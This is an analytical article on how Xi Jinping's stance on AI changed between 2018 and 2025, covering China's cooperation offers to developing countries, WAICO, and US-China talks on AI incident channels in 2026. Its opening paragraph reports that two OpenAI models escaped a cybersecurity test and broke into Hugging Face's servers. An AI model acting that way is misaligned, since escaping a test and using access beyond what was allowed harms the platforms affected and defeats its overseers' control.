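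An incident that summer had already raised concern about loss of control. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan, in a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, wrote that a growing number of people now saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. Zhong also blamed the incident on America's market-led approach to AI. Such warnings can therefore express real concern and also be useful for criticising the United States.

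Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the warning. The essay repeats Xi's July formula on monitoring, emergency response and human control, and calls for "red lines" without defining them. It recommends that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief, and does not call for slower development. An essay in *Qiushi* can show what the party's editors consider acceptable to say about AI, but it does not bind Chinese developers or commit Xi to the claim about human survival, which he has not made in either readout or in the Shanghai speech.

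## How did China's stance towards other countries change?

In 2018 Xi spoke of the outside world only in terms of competition. In 2025 he still aimed to compete, but he also offered cooperation, mainly to developing countries. The offer fills the last paragraph of the 2025 readout, and ChinaTalk's contributor calls it "wholly novel". It was new to the study sessions, but China had been making similar offers since before the 2018 session.

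| Point | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Gain the initiative in "global science and technology competition" | "Win superiority" in AI; hold the initiative in its development and governance |
| Benefit to others | Not mentioned | AI can be an "international public good" |
| Developing countries | Not mentioned | Help the Global South build its technological capabilities; narrow the global gap in AI |
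| International rules | Not mentioned | Coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards; form global frameworks "at an early date" |

The quotations are from DigiChina's translation for 2018 and CSET's for 2025. In 2018 Xi also said in passing that AI was affecting the structure of international politics and economics. He did not name the United States or any other foreign country in either readout.

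In 2018 Xi wanted the initiative in science and technology, and by 2025 he also wanted it in governance, which made influence over the rules part of the competition. "Superiority" may be too strong a translation. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, which includes a second English version of the 2025 readout, has "gain an advantage". In that version, Xi also asked for a "widely accepted" global framework, a qualification missing from CSET's translation. If rules need wide acceptance, it is harder for any one group of countries to impose them on others, including China.

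### Cooperation before the 2018 session

The 2018 readout does not mention cooperation, even though it is the longer of the two. But China had a policy of cooperating on AI at the time. On 17 September 2018, six weeks before the session, Xi sent a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He wrote that AI raised new questions about law, security, jobs, ethics and government, and that countries needed to deepen their cooperation to answer them. He added that China was willing to work with others to develop AI, keep it safe and share the results.

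The 2017 AI plan went into more detail. In it, the State Council promised to take an active part in the global governance of AI and to cooperate on laws and international rules. It wanted to set up joint research centres with countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, and to speed up their adoption of AI. It also proposed to promote the founding of an international AI organisation, eight years before China proposed WAICO. Kevin Neville, a researcher who contributed to DigiChina's collection of comments, lists international cooperation among the goals of the 2017 plan that Xi echoed in 2025.

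In September 2018, Xi offered cooperation to a foreign audience, but in October he spoke to party leaders about competition. The lack of any mention of cooperation in Xinhua's report of the October session therefore reflects what Xi chose to tell the Politburo, or what Xinhua chose to report, and not the whole of Chinese policy. By 2025, Xi was speaking to party leaders about both cooperation and competition.

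Much of the 2017 plan's passage on foreign resources was about how China could benefit from cooperation. Chinese companies were to buy and invest in AI firms abroad, and foreign companies were to open research centres in China. In 2025 Xi spoke instead about what China could offer other countries. By then the US government had made it much harder for Chinese companies to acquire American technology, and DeepSeek had released models that people in other countries wanted to use.

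### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The main step between the two sessions came on 18 October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. The initiative, a short statement of principles, called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, for developing countries to have a greater say in the rules, and for discussions at the United Nations on a new international institution. It also objected to exclusive groups and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains, a day after the United States tightened its export controls on chips.

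In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. The United States supported the resolution, and China followed it with an action plan that September. The last paragraph of the 2025 readout summarised a diplomatic programme that was already 18 months old.

In the DigiChina collection, Helen Toner was struck by the paragraph's prominence and expected the theme to continue because the United States was retreating from international leadership. In February 2025, China had signed the Paris AI summit declaration and the United States had refused. An American retreat could explain why Xi gave the subject more weight that April, but it cannot explain why the policy began in October 2023, when the Biden administration was actively pursuing its own AI diplomacy.

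### What Xi meant by a "public good"

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be prevented from using it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Scott Singer thinks Xi took the term from the Venice statement of September 2024, issued by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. If so, the scientists' ideas had reached the top of the party, and Singer sees this as a "narrow but viable" way towards shared norms.

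Xi may have picked up the term "public good" from Xue Lan, a policy scholar who has lectured the Politburo three times. Xue was the lead author of a report that described AI safety as a global public good, and he was in the group behind the Venice statement. ChinaTalk's contributor accepts this possibility but argues that Xi changed the term's meaning. The scientists in Venice called AI *safety* a public good because preventing a disaster in one country also protects people elsewhere. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a paragraph about spreading the technology. The contributor thinks Xi wanted compatible rules around the world so that other countries could adopt Chinese AI easily and would have less reason to resist it.

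The contributor also objects to the translation. Xi said "international" (国际), but Xinhua's English report uses "global", the word Singer quotes. The contributor takes "global" to treat the world as a single whole, whereas "international" refers only to dealings between nations, in which some partners may be treated better than others. The contributor's interpretation, admittedly a cynical one, is that Xi was offering a good deal to countries that work with China.

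The objection about meaning is much stronger than the one about translation. Xi was not avoiding the word "global", since he used it in the same paragraph to describe the AI gap and the governance frameworks he wanted. "International public good" is also a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, which officials had applied to the Belt and Road for years. This weakens Singer's case too, because Xi did not need the Venice statement to come up with the phrase. Neville says only that it fits China's broader diplomatic efforts.

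Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 supports the view that he meant benefits. He said that China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI", and gave the UN resolution, the action plan and WAICO as examples. He also called on countries to encourage open source, meaning software that anyone can download and modify. ChinaTalk's contributor had suspected that Xi was hinting at open source in 2025, with models such as DeepSeek's R1 in mind. An open model comes fairly close to the economists' definition of a public good, but most of China's other offers don't, because China decides who receives them.

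### WAICO and the offers of July 2026

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that aimed to export American AI to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The other signatories Xinhua names are Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, and none of them is a leading developer of advanced AI. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November.

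The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", the same three words Xi used at the 2025 study session. Xinhua's summary mentions no power to make binding rules, inspect developers or penalise members. These aims could suit a body that writes technical standards or one that mostly runs conferences and training courses. WAICO has 29 founders and the UN has 193 members, so it is a long way from the widely accepted framework Xi asked for.

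Xi announced three offers to developing countries the day after the signing:

- 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years.
- Centres for cooperation on applying AI, to be developed with six groupings of countries. Four are regional: ASEAN in South-East Asia, the Arab League, the African Union, and CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean. The other two, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, have China as a member.
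- Access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, their main bloc at the UN. The weather system could matter more to a poor country exposed to storms and floods. Xi did not offer chips or computing power, which many developing countries lack and Chinese companies are also short of.

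He criticized the United States more openly than in either readout, though he still did not name it. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI, a phrase likely to appeal to former colonies.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that the UN does not regard WAICO as a hostile rival. The Chinese foreign ministry still describes the UN as the main channel for governing AI. China is also courting foreign companies. In October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang invited the business leaders and academics on a Tsinghua University advisory board, chaired by Tim Cook, to support and take part in WAICO. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members*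 (2026) reports that they praised China's progress in AI and promised to stay in the Chinese market, but it reports no promise about WAICO.

The United States, by contrast, opposes global regulation of AI, President Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement on 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles, China News Service reported. Some countries may find it hard to stay on good terms with both sides. Indonesia, for example, is a founding member of WAICO, and American companies now need a licence for most sales of advanced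 chips to it.

### Talks with the United States

The Chinese and US governments held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under Trump as part of the trade negotiations. In New York on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The discussion did not cover export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry called the talks the "first dialogue" on AI, meaning the first within the trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

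Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next round in November. The two governments' statements, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese government still wrote "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

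Beijing does not want its AI dialogue with the US to replace wider negotiations. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "an important pathway" and repeated that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

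The agreement left most of the practical questions open. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that negotiators had been short of time in September and planned to discuss specific problems in November. It suggested they first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report them. Without such rules, reporting would depend on each government's willingness to admit embarrassing failures to its main rival.

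Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Bessent was more optimistic. He expected the two countries to share methods of testing AI and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

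When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports both remarks, but not the agreement on military AI that Bessent announced the next day. The agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but so far the only account of it is American. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

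No public report of the November round of the AI dialogue is known as of early December 2026. In Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.
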